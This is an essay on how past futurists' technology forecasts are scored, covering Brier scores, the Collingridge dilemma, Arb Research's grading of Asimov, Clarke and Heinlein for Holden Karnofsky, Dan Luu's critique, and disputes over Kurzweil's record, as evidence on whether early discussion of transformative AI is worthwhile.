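# The track record of futurists and technology forecasters, and whether early discussion of profound AI-driven change is worth its cost

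## How forecasts are scored, and what discussing the future early can cost

Technology forecasting means predicting what people will be able to build, when they will build it and what will follow. Engineers, science fiction writers, government panels and professional futurists have published such forecasts for generations. Many of the dates they named have passed, so those forecasts can now be scored. Long-range forecasts, which look ten or more years ahead, attract the most interest because they bear on whether a society can prepare for a large change.

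Artificial intelligence (AI) has given the scoring of past forecasts a practical purpose. Some researchers think AI may change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They call such AI transformative, and they want research, debate and public warning about it to start years or decades before the matter is pressing. One of them is Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy when he wrote *the track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He takes up the economist Tyler Cowen's challenge to assess how well past thinkers predicted the future, without picking only those famous for having got something right. If they predicted it badly, a sceptic can argue, people today should work on present suffering or humanity's general capabilities instead of the distant future. Judging that argument requires some understanding of how to score forecasts and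 of the drawbacks and benefits of early discussion.

### Four claims inside one prediction

A prediction about technology can be right or wrong about whether the thing is possible, when it arrives, how widely people use it, and how it affects society. In 1979 the philosopher Patrick Suppes predicted that by 2020 or shortly afterwards students would hold the kind of intimate dialogue described in Plato's *Phaedrus* with a computer tutor. Croy (1996) quotes the prediction in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Chatbots that can hold such a dialogue fairly well reached the general public in late 2022, so Suppes did well on possibility and timing. How many students learn this way and how much they gain are separate questions. Croy cites research in which pupils with a one-to-one tutor scored two standard deviations above pupils in an ordinary class, but the arrival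 of computer tutors does not show that they produce the same gain.

Forecasters often fail to distinguish between a technology being possible and its being in use. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that forecast true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

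Predicting how a technology will be used is also not enough to predict its social effects. The historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg observed that many harms appear only when people use an apparently benign technology on a massive scale. His example is the insecticide DDT, which farmers and health workers adopted to raise harvests and kill disease-carrying pests, but which became a threat as its use spread. Someone could have predicted DDT's invention, and even the year, without foreseeing the damage.

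Some statements about the future are not predictions. The SF Encyclopedia points out that science fiction writers mostly write about what could happen and seldom regard themselves as prophets. Similarly, if people heed a warning and avert the event, it is a mistake to score the warning as a failed forecast.

### From hit rates to Brier scores

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of a forecaster's checkable predictions that came true. It is easy to understand but discards a lot of information, such as how close a wrong forecast came. For example, Muehlhauser cites a precise forecast from 1972 that the carbon dioxide concentration would be 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so a strict scorer would record a miss, even though the forecaster got the direction right and the amount nearly right.

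The hit rate also ignores confidence. A forecaster who is right half the time looks sensible if they claimed 50% confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score that takes confidence into account. For a yes-or-no event it is now usually written

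(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's overall score is the average across all the forecasts. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty and complete error every time.

Suppose two forecasters publish the same list of ten inventions that may appear by 2040, and five of them appear. Both have a hit rate of 50%. The bold forecaster gave each invention a 90% chance. Each of the five hits scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the five misses scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.41. The cautious forecaster gave each invention a 50% chance and so scores 0.25 on every one. Lower scores are better, so the bold forecaster would have done much better by giving every invention a 50% chance, which requires no thought about the inventions.

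The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are of little use to anyone deciding which invention to prepare for. A colleague who gave 80% to the five inventions that appeared and 30% to the five that did not would have an average score of 0.065 on the same list, far better than either forecaster's. Good forecasting therefore requires telling likely events from unlikely ones as well as being honest about doubt.

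Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed, a habit that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, describes as "hedging" or "playing the system". The squaring achieves this. If a forecaster believes that the true chance is q but announces p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

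Only the term (p − q)² depends on what the forecaster announces, and it is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe.

### Compared with what?

A forecaster's score means little until it is compared with the score of a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". In Brier's own example, a forecaster gave the chance of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. The forecaster scored 0.19. Giving a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, and giving the long-run climate average of 20% would have scored 0.44. The forecaster therefore knew something about the weather on particular occasions that the averages did not contain. These scores are double what the formula above would give, because Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, producing a scale from 0 to 2.

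Technology forecasts are rarely easy to compare with random guessing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would stay the same, expand or contract. As Muehlhauser explains, random guessing would be right one time in three on a question like that. A futurist who describes life in fifty years in detail isn't choosing from a list of alternatives, so the success rate of guessing is unknown. Karnofsky asks whether getting half of one's predictions right is any better than flipping a coin for each. The answer depends on the predictions, since getting half right would be a poor result for near-certainties but an impressive one for very specific inventions.

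Scorers of old predictions therefore often add a difficulty rating, a judgement of how surprising a prediction was when the forecaster made it. Arb Research, a consultancy that scored a large set of old predictions for Karnofsky, used five steps:

1. already generally known
2. the consensus of experts
3. speculative but on trend
4. above the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

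The scale is useful, but it depends on a modern reader's sense of what people expected decades ago. Arb lowered one prediction to step 3 after Karnofsky had drafted his account. Karnofsky disagreed because he found it more impressive than any prediction that remained at step 4. With small samples, a few such judgments can change the overall assessment of a forecaster.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Events tend to be less predictable the further ahead they are, but how fast predictability falls varies. Specialists outdid generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every topic. A poor record on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence about another. Most past futurists also gave no probabilities,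 which is one of several obstacles to scoring them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Forecasts matter for policy because there may be a limited period in which anyone can act on them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people could still change it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

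Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how manufacturers designed cars and how people used them, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Later generations could see these effects but could change little cheaply, because so much else had come to depend on the car. Cars already existed in 1908, so nobody needed to forecast whether or when they would arrive. Guiding their development would have required a forecast of their use and effects, which nobody could make.

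Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than giving up on control or seeking better predictions. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring projects with low fixed costs, and avoiding large systems with long lead times. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much of it to buy requires some estimate of how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be. Planners in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring a kind of pollution they had not imagined. Croy thinks foresight comes in degrees. By 1990 people could say far more about the likely consequences of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could have said about the petrol car.

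Experience since 1980 supports a moderate reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of risk management, rejects the extreme version, in which adequate control is impossible. New technologies often do harm in ways regulators already understand, such as through combustion fumes or toxic waste. In civil aviation and nuclear power, where the feared event is rare and catastrophic, engineers built in several layers of protection without being able to predict which failure would occur. The article gives less reason for optimism about risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and about "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI arguably belongs in both groups.

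### What early discussion costs and buys

Discussing a future technology early most obviously takes up labour. A researcher who spends a year on a machine that does not exist has a year less to work on existing ones. Critics of speculation base their case on this opportunity cost, meaning what the same money, labour or attention would have achieved elsewhere or later. Public attention is also limited, so a legislature that holds hearings on a remote danger has less time for a present one. Forecasters may also lose credibility, which is harder to measure. If a change they announce does not come on time, fewer people may listen to their next warning, even if they were wrong only about the date.

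Discussing a technology early can also speed up its development, by convincing investors and governments that it is worth having. Collingridge described a related mechanism in energy planning called the hedging circle. As Genus and Stirling recount it, planners assumed generous growth in demand and built supply to match, and consumers responded by using more energy. The forecast came true partly because the planners had acted on it. This also complicates scoring, since a forecast that comes true this way is weak evidence of foresight.

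Early discussion may lead to bad rules. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, some early efforts to regulate cyber activities overreached. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

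One benefit of early discussion is lead time, the time between when preparation starts and when it is needed. Legal institutions tend to change more slowly than technology, so they need an early start. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses this mismatch, usually called the "pacing problem". Early discussion can also produce a field of trained specialists. They take years to gain experience, so extra funding in an emergency can't produce them in time.

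The remaining benefit of early discussion is that it can influence choices while they are still open. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares this to a pandemic, where border closures work best at the start, when information is poorest, and may achieve little once the disease has spread widely. In such cases, waiting for better evidence means missing the period when it would have helped.

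### Where the record bears on the decision

A poor forecasting record is a strong reason to avoid plans that depend on the forecast being right. A city that cancels a railway because it expects driverless cars by a certain year is making a large bet that the cars will work, arrive on time and be used as expected. Training a few dozen specialists, or agreeing on which signs to watch for, is a much smaller commitment and can be useful across a wide range of arrival dates.

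Even a small chance of a profound change can justify spending on preparation. The expected saving is roughly the chance of the change, times the damage it would do, times the share of that damage that preparation would avert. With a 5% chance, damage of $100 billion and preparation that averts 1% of it, the expected saving is $50 million, so the preparation is worth buying if it costs less than that. If the poor record of past futurists persuades someone to lower the chance to 1%, the expected saving falls to $10 million, which still justifies some spending. Karnofsky argues along these lines that even if forecasts of transformative AI are no better than the weakest he examined, the possibility still deserves to be taken seriously.

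The weakest part of the calculation is the share of damage averted. If early thinkers misjudge what the technology will look like, their preparations may avert nothing or may lock in a mistake. Croy's objection to Collingridge also applies here: the mere possibility of trouble cannot justify any particular expense, because there are always more possible troubles than money. Someone has to decide which unlikely problems to spend money on, and a record of which kinds of prediction have tended to come true is one of the few guides available.

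## The view that past futurists did well enough to be taken seriously

Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Some people cannot name a flaw in the argument but still distrust it, because they doubt that anyone can say something meaningful about events so far away. In *the track record of futurists seems fine*, he answers them by asking how earlier attempts turned out. He needs past futurists only to have done well enough that nobody can dismiss a forecast merely because it concerns events decades away.

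### The choice of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Cowen had warned against selecting thinkers who are famous for having been right. Karnofsky therefore wanted people who had made predictions resembling those about AI, had put reasonable thought into them, and were famous for something other than being right. He remembered the phrase "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, searched for it and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He briefly checked that their predictions were relevant, but says he did not try out other writers and discard them.

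The selection of these writers was not entirely independent of their forecasting ability. Clarke owed part of his reputation to a 1945 article proposing communications satellites, and Asimov wrote a great deal of popular science. One of Karnofsky's readers also thought it plausible that science fiction ages badly when its author misjudges the future, in which case the writers people still read are probably better forecasters than average.

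Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research did the study in about eight weeks. They gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction. They left out fiction because a novelist who puts a robot in a story is not claiming that such robots will exist. They searched the files with software and by eye, and contractors helped grade the predictions they found. A prediction got 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if unambiguously wrong.

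The graders also separated predictions only about what a technology would be able to do from those about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Arb dropped predictions unrelated to technology and rated the difficulty of the rest on its five-step scale.

Karnofsky counted only predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Each cell below gives the number of right, wrong and ambiguous predictions, followed by the hit rate, which excludes the ambiguous ones.

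| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 / 29 / 14 (44%) | 129 / 148 / 48 (47%) | 19 / 41 / 7 (32%) |
| Technology only | 11 / 4 / 8 (73%) | 85 / 82 / 29 (51%) | 14 / 20 / 6 (41%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 / 11 / 7 (48%) | 14 / 10 / 4 (58%) | 1 / 16 / 1 (6%) |
| Technology only, difficulty 4 or 5, with a definite date | 5 / 1 / 4 (83%) | 6 / 5 / 2 (55%) | 0 / 1 / 1 (0%) |

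Karnofsky says Asimov and Clarke got about half their predictions right and Heinlein closer to 35%. He was most impressed by Asimov, found Clarke hard to judge but solid overall, and thought Heinlein's record was really bad. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, similarly says the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their difficult predictions than on their predictions overall. This is surprising, because predictions that depart from the trend should fail more often. Both men may have had real insight, but the graders knew how things had turned out when they rated the difficulty, and a detailed prediction may look more prescient to someone who knows it came true. The bottom row has too few outcomes to settle the question. Asimov's 83% is based on six clear outcomes, and a fair coin lands heads at least five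 times in six tosses about one time in nine.

### Some hits and misses

Asimov's best-known predictions come from a 1964 essay for the *New York Times*, in which he imagined visiting a World's Fair in 2014 (none was held that year). He expected that "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars", with a crewed expedition being planned. He also expected telephones with screens for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". Karnofsky thinks this prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. But Asimov also predicted that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road, and that visitors to the fair would watch life-size ballet inside a slowly revolving transparent cube.

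Clarke wrote in 1964 that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Arb later lowered this prediction's difficulty score to 3, against Karnofsky's judgement. The lower score is defensible, since the satellite Telstar had already relayed television across the Atlantic in 1962. Clarke also expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983, and thought that fusion-powered factories might be extracting metals from seawater before the end of the century.

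In 1950, Heinlein correctly predicted a personal telephone small enough to carry in a handbag. He also predicted that explorers would find intelligent life on Mars. Several of his correct predictions were easy to get right, such as that nobody would soon travel through time. Karnofsky gave him credit for saying that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until Karnofsky found another text in which Heinlein said that medicine would conquer it.

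### What Karnofsky infers

His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Three writers who predicted the future casually, without probabilities and with little stated reasoning, got about half of their predictions right, including many that were not obvious.
2. People who forecast transformative AI today take much more care.
3. Their forecasts are therefore probably at least as reliable as the writers' predictions were.
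4. Even a 50% chance that this is the most important century is enough to make the claim worth taking seriously.

The conclusion is only that the AI forecasts deserve much more attention than most people gave them in 2022, which does not require believing them. Step 3 follows only if the AI forecasts are also the same kind of prediction as the ones Arb graded.

### Was it really about half?

The figure depends on how one counts the 69 ambiguous predictions. Counting them as misses lowers Asimov's figure to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. That is the harshest possible count, because Arb's middle grade covers unclear cases as well as near misses.

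Futurists' measured accuracy also depends on how a grader interprets their predictions. In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik flew only eight years later. Arb's data collector replied that Heinlein meant travel for the masses, because the passage is about a frail aunt who has retired to the Moon. The reader found the original text and conceded that the context made Arb's interpretation more plausible.

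A second dispute, over space travel, remained unsettled. Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery: "It's yours when you pay for it." Arb read this as a prediction of cheap commercial flights and marked it wrong. The reader took it to mean that only money stood in the way, which would make it roughly right. Arb had also marked correct Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The data collector agreed with the reader that this grade was a mistake and said he would change it to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was a complete miss.

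In *Robert Heinlein’ famous predictions* (Wright 2007), the science fiction writer John C. Wright, a sympathetic grader, marks twenty of Heinlein's predictions from A to D. He gave six an A or B, five a C and nine a lower mark. Leaving out the Cs as near misses gives a hit rate of 40%, not far above Arb's 32% for a larger set. Some of the marks are generous. Wright gave a B to the prediction that communism would vanish from the planet, although a communist party still governs China. Friendly and unfriendly graders may therefore differ greatly on single predictions but still reach similar overall assessments of Heinlein.

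In its published spreadsheet of Clarke's predictions, Arb graded some generously and others harshly. Clarke wrote that machines might one day organise solid matter "from the atoms upwards", and Arb counted this as a correct prediction of 3D printing, though ordinary 3D printers do not build objects atom by atom. Arb also marked as correct a remark that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, while noting that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". Yet Arb marked a prediction of large-scale fish farming to feed a growing population as wrong, and fish farms now supply roughly half of the fish that people eat.

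The percentages are also less reliable than they look because of how Arb's spreadsheet divides the text into predictions. In 1986 Clarke wrote a single sentence listing the jobs that robots would do by 2019, and Arb entered at least five of them separately. Four count as hits: undersea explorer, heavy-construction worker, crime fighter and nuclear plant inspector. These hits are hardly independent, since someone who foresaw robots working outside factories would probably have got several of them right.

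The other issue is that most of the predictions had no dates, so Arb usually filled in the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Clarke wrote in 1960, without naming a year, that the time would "certainly come" when surgeons could operate on patients a world away. In its spreadsheet, Arb assigned this prediction to 1997 and marked it wrong because remote surgery is rare. Another grader could reasonably have left the prediction open.

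A later exercise gives a rough idea of how well two graders agree. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Spicer (2025) announced an attempt to automate parts of Arb's method with AI models. Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* describes a test on one newspaper article by Asimov. The model and Arb identified ten of the same predictions and gave seven of them the same score. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions to bring the model's harsher scores closer to Arb's, so agreement might have been lower without that change. The number of predictions that the model found in the article also varied from 12 to 17 between runs, which makes a hit rate hard to measure precisely.

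Karnofsky admits that he has no quantitative benchmark for whether getting half right is good, and that he is making a judgement call. Journalists who reread Asimov's 1964 essay praised it more than its scores warrant. Vice recounted that NPR called the predictions "right on" and Business Insider "spot on". A sceptic could point out that someone who bet against every prediction in Arb's three lists would have won 218 times out of 389, and so would have beaten the writers. But that person would not have known in 1964 that people would one day read books on their telephones. Asimov could have named countless other devices that never appeared, so getting even a third of such specific claims right suggests some knowledge of where technology was heading.

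### Whether more care makes better forecasts

Karnofsky argues that AI forecasts deserve more trust than Asimov's because more work went into them. He cites surveys of hundreds of AI researchers. He also cites reports on which Open Philanthropy's staff spent thousands of hours weighing arguments and counterarguments. These reports generally came from people who had practised calibration and who stated their uncertainty as probabilities. He believes that the science fiction writers were mostly guessing off the cuff.

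That description doesn't fit all their work. Clarke's *Interplanetary Flight* (1950) uses assumptions about engine temperature and pressure to derive the exhaust speed that future rockets might reach, and Arb counted the result as one of Clarke's correct predictions. Karnofsky himself complains that many of Clarke's predictions were about the technical details of rocketry. If part of Clarke's success came from knowing his subject well, the gap in effort between him and modern forecasters is smaller than the argument assumes.

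Forecasters who put in more effort also did not reliably score higher. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a celebrated work of professional futurism, was about 45% accurate by one grading, which is close to Asimov's score. Karnofsky also mentions two other studies, which found old forecasts to be 76% and 37% accurate overall, but says he cannot interpret these figures without knowing how hard the forecasts were. The same problem affects any comparison between the professionals and the novelists.

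One reader of his essay expected the careful AI reports to do somewhat worse than the Big Three, because people who write for institutions try to look respectable as well as be right. Arb's data collector replied that novelists also have a strong incentive, to be entertaining, but neither of them gave figures.

Stated probabilities are the most important improvement here, but the study does not test them. Karnofsky did not ask Arb to assess how confident the writers were. He regards overconfidence as a separate failing from the inability to make interesting predictions that are reasonably likely to come true, and he suspects that older conventions discouraged writers from expressing doubt. The distinction is sound, but it means that the study is evidence only about whether people can think of the right possibilities. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for transformative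 AI also needs to know whether events that a forecaster gives a 50% chance happen about half the time.

### From gadgets to a changed civilisation

One reader was a little sceptical of how useful the evidence is, because Karnofsky's claims are so much more dramatic than the predictions Arb graded, such as a telephone with a screen. His claims concern AI that does scientific research far better and faster than people can, followed by an explosion in productivity and a fundamental change in society.

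Karnofsky's counts allow a partial check. Subtracting the technology-only predictions from the totals leaves those about technology's interaction with the economy and culture. Asimov got 12 of these right and 25 wrong, Clarke 44 right and 66 wrong, and Heinlein 5 right and 21 wrong. Together, the three writers were right on 35% of these predictions, compared with 51% of those about what technology would be able to do. The difference is largest for Asimov, who was right on 73% of his technology-only predictions and 32% of the others.

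Scientific American (2014) likewise concluded that the technology in the 1964 essay had been relatively easy to foresee, while human nature had not. But some of Asimov's social predictions were fairly accurate. Open Culture (2013) quotes him as expecting a world population of 6.5 billion and a United States population of 350 million in 2014. The actual figures were about 7.3 billion and 320 million, so he was within roughly 12% on both. He also expected a worldwide birth control campaign to have had a serious effect by then, and birth rates did fall steeply in most of the world. However, such trends move slowly and anyone could consult the numbers in 1964, whereas transformative AI would be a break with the trend.

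This weakens the comparison Karnofsky relies on. The record supports his claim about what AI will be able to do more than his claim about its effects on society. A person could accept his reading of the study and still be much less confident in an economic explosion than in capable machines.

### Whether even odds are enough

Karnofsky accepts that forecasts of transformative AI may be as good as Asimov's, which were right about half the time on hard questions, or may be "basically crap", like Heinlein's. He thinks this uncertainty is still enough to justify taking them seriously. Averaging the two men's records on difficult predictions, 48% and 6%, gives a hit rate of about 27%. That would be enough to justify serious study of a change as large as the one he describes.

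A hit rate measures a whole batch of predictions, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. Heinlein was right about the portable telephone and wrong about Martians, and his average is little help in judging either prediction. Giving transformative AI a 27% chance on this basis assumes that it is a typical member of the batch, but its scale makes it unusual. The probability has to rest mostly on evidence about AI itself.

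Karnofsky's threshold is also low enough that the study's exact results hardly affect his conclusion. If a record like Heinlein's is good enough, neither correcting a few dozen disputed grades nor using a strict grader's lower totals would change his mind. A sceptic would need to show that long-range technology forecasts are almost worthless, which is hard to maintain given the successes of Asimov and Clarke. Someone who accepts this can still disagree with him about how much attention the forecasts deserve, because that depends on what the attention would achieve and what else it could be spent on.

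## The view that past futurists did badly because of how they reasoned

A sceptic who thinks long-range technology forecasts are almost worthless can cite a 2022 study by the software engineer Dan Luu. His verdict was much harsher than the one in Karnofsky's essay, published the same year. Luu wanted to know whether to believe people who forecast the problems of the next 10 to 50 years. Few of them have a track record that long, so he looked at earlier forecasters to see which ways of reasoning had worked.

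To avoid choosing favourites, Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He left out a few, mostly because he could not find predictions by them that he could grade. Everyone who remained had a poor record, so he had no successful forecasters to compare them with. He therefore added some people whom he remembered as having been right about technology, and he admits that picking them from memory could have biased the comparison. These are the people he scored:

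| Forecaster | What Luu examined | Predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 4 of 59 (7%) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | the opening of *Futurewise* (1998) | 8 of 79 (10%) |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | nine predictions from 2004, mostly for the next 5 to 10 years | 4.5 of 9 (50%) |
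| Bryan Caplan, economist | his settled public bets | 23 of 23 (100%) |

The first three come from Wikipedia's list and the last two from Luu's memory. Five other futurists on the list had made too few clear predictions to score reliably. Luu also admired some 1990s memos by Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft, who foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. The memos gave no dates, so he did not score them.

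Caplan has a perfect record because he deliberately plays it safe, waiting for someone to make a rash claim and then betting against it. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, and he won by one month. Luu values such bets as a check on exaggeration, but points out that Caplan's method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. The method is therefore of little use to a society that wants decades of warning.

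### One big idea for every question

Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied one or two favourite ideas to every subject and knew little about the subjects themselves. Kurzweil's favourite idea was that technological progress is exponential and keeps accelerating. Kaku's was quantum physics. He expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 but fibre optics to survive, partly because he regarded only fibre optics as a quantum technology.

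The most convincing example concerns life expectancy. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the human lifespan was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved that date to 2029. According to Luu, life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide when Kurzweil made the original claim. Anyone could have looked this up in 2001, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight.

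Dixon got some trends right but misjudged their consequences. He foresaw that telephone lines would become cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was also sometimes right for the wrong reason. For example, he said that software would always have bugs because programmers would have to keep rewriting it for new chips. Software still has bugs, but for other reasons, so this correct prediction is little reason to trust his next one.

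The accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail and examined their own mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought readers had graded him too generously. By contrast, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Luu looked briefly at other pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists.

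Luu had written nearly all of his study before he read Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, which reaches a similar conclusion about people with big ideas. The agreement is reassuring because their evidence is so different. Tetlock's forecasters answered narrow questions, generally outside their own fields, while Luu's best forecasters predicted the future of an industry they worked in.

Some of Luu's own cases fit the diagnosis poorly. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft had information as good as Gates had a decade earlier, yet he said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant market share. Kaku did badly despite having interviewed more than 150 scientists. The physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote more than any of the others about why earlier futurists had failed, but Luu found no correct predictions among those of his that had come due. John Naisbitt, who relied on counting newspaper stories,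 had a better sense of the general direction of change than most of the futurists on the list.

The two groups also differed in what they tried to predict, not only in how they reasoned. Yegge mostly looked 5 to 10 years ahead and predicted moderate changes, while the futurists often looked further ahead and predicted revolutionary ones. Luu shows convincingly that several famous futurists reasoned badly. His evidence that experts could have done well over 20 or 30 years is much weaker, because hardly anyone in his contrast group tried to predict that far ahead.

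### How different graders scored Kurzweil

Kurzweil's record shows how much a score depends on the grader. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains many predictions for 2009, 2019 and later dates, and several people have graded them.

Kurzweil has graded his own predictions at least twice. The first time, he counted 108 predictions and called 102 of them entirely or essentially correct, as John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two.

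In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, tried to get a more independent answer. He divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong asked 34 volunteers to rate 105 statements about 2019, and more than half of their ratings were an outright "false".

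| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's second panel | 105 for 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |
| Luu | 59 for various years up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The panels' figures count "weakly true" predictions as true and "weakly false" ones as false. Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% are for different sets of predictions. Luu graded a list on Wikipedia because the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited it when repeating the 86% claim. That list includes predictions for 2019, which the volunteers also found much less accurate than those for 2009.

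Kurzweil and Luu both graded Kurzweil's prediction that cables would be disappearing by 2009. Kurzweil had written that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard" would use short-distance wireless technology. He marked this correct because Bluetooth and Wi-Fi were spreading, and pointed out that he had not said cables would already be gone. Luu marked it wrong because even in 2022 cables had not come close to disappearing. Armstrong rated it "weakly true" in a trial run before he recruited volunteers, noting that his own office was full of cables but that wireless devices had become more common. A reader who went through the list device by device thought Kurzweil was right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the rest.

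These graders mostly agreed about what was on a typical desk, but Kurzweil graded the direction of change, Luu asked whether the world looked as the prediction implied, and Armstrong gave partial credit. None of them cited sales figures, which would at least have shown how many keyboards and printers were wireless.

Kurzweil often interprets his own predictions too generously. He marked as correct his prediction that people would use displays built into eyeglasses, because such products existed. Luu replies that pilots already used head-mounted displays in 1999, so by that standard the prediction was true when Kurzweil made it. Kurzweil also predicted that people would create most text by dictation. He conceded that they did not, yet marked the prediction "partially correct".

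A forecaster's score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so the forecast scored 50% even though nobody had built the intelligent roads.

The panels' percentages measure accuracy but not foresight. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so even a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would count as true. The prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a major political issue, a prediction Armstrong considered far from obvious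 in 1999.

Rennie argues that Kurzweil's best predictions were unoriginal. Admirers praise Kurzweil for writing in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. But by 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals on the Minitel system to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. Rennie took that figure from a newspaper article that also said the vision of an electronic society had "proved illusory" in the United States. Kurzweil therefore backed an existing idea when some informed Americans had begun to doubt it.

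Some professional futurists have sided with Kurzweil. Andy Hines, in *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, called Kurzweil's self-grades "essentially sound". This is weak support, because Hines had also graded his own group's forecasts, marking 66% of them correct. The volunteers had less reason to be lenient, and neither panel marked more than 50% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 correct.

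### Luu's case against Karnofsky and Arb

In an appendix, Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly overstating the evidence in favour of futurists. For example, Arb marked as right a passage by Asimov that mostly asks questions, such as whether the public would lose interest in sport if computers made results more predictable. Luu would not count this as a prediction, because no outcome could have made it false. He would also have left out a passage saying that something "may well" happen. He adds that Arb itself described the predictions as usually very vague, so their hit rates cannot justify confidence in precise forecasts about AI. This is a good objection, and it applies even if one accepts all of Arb's grades.

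Luu is less persuasive on Armstrong's ratings. Karnofsky had called Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", partly because 12% of the second panel's ratings were "true" and others were "weakly true". Luu objects to adding up all the ratings because volunteers could skip statements. He prefers to average the ratings for each statement and round the result, and by that method only 3 of the 105 statements are "true".

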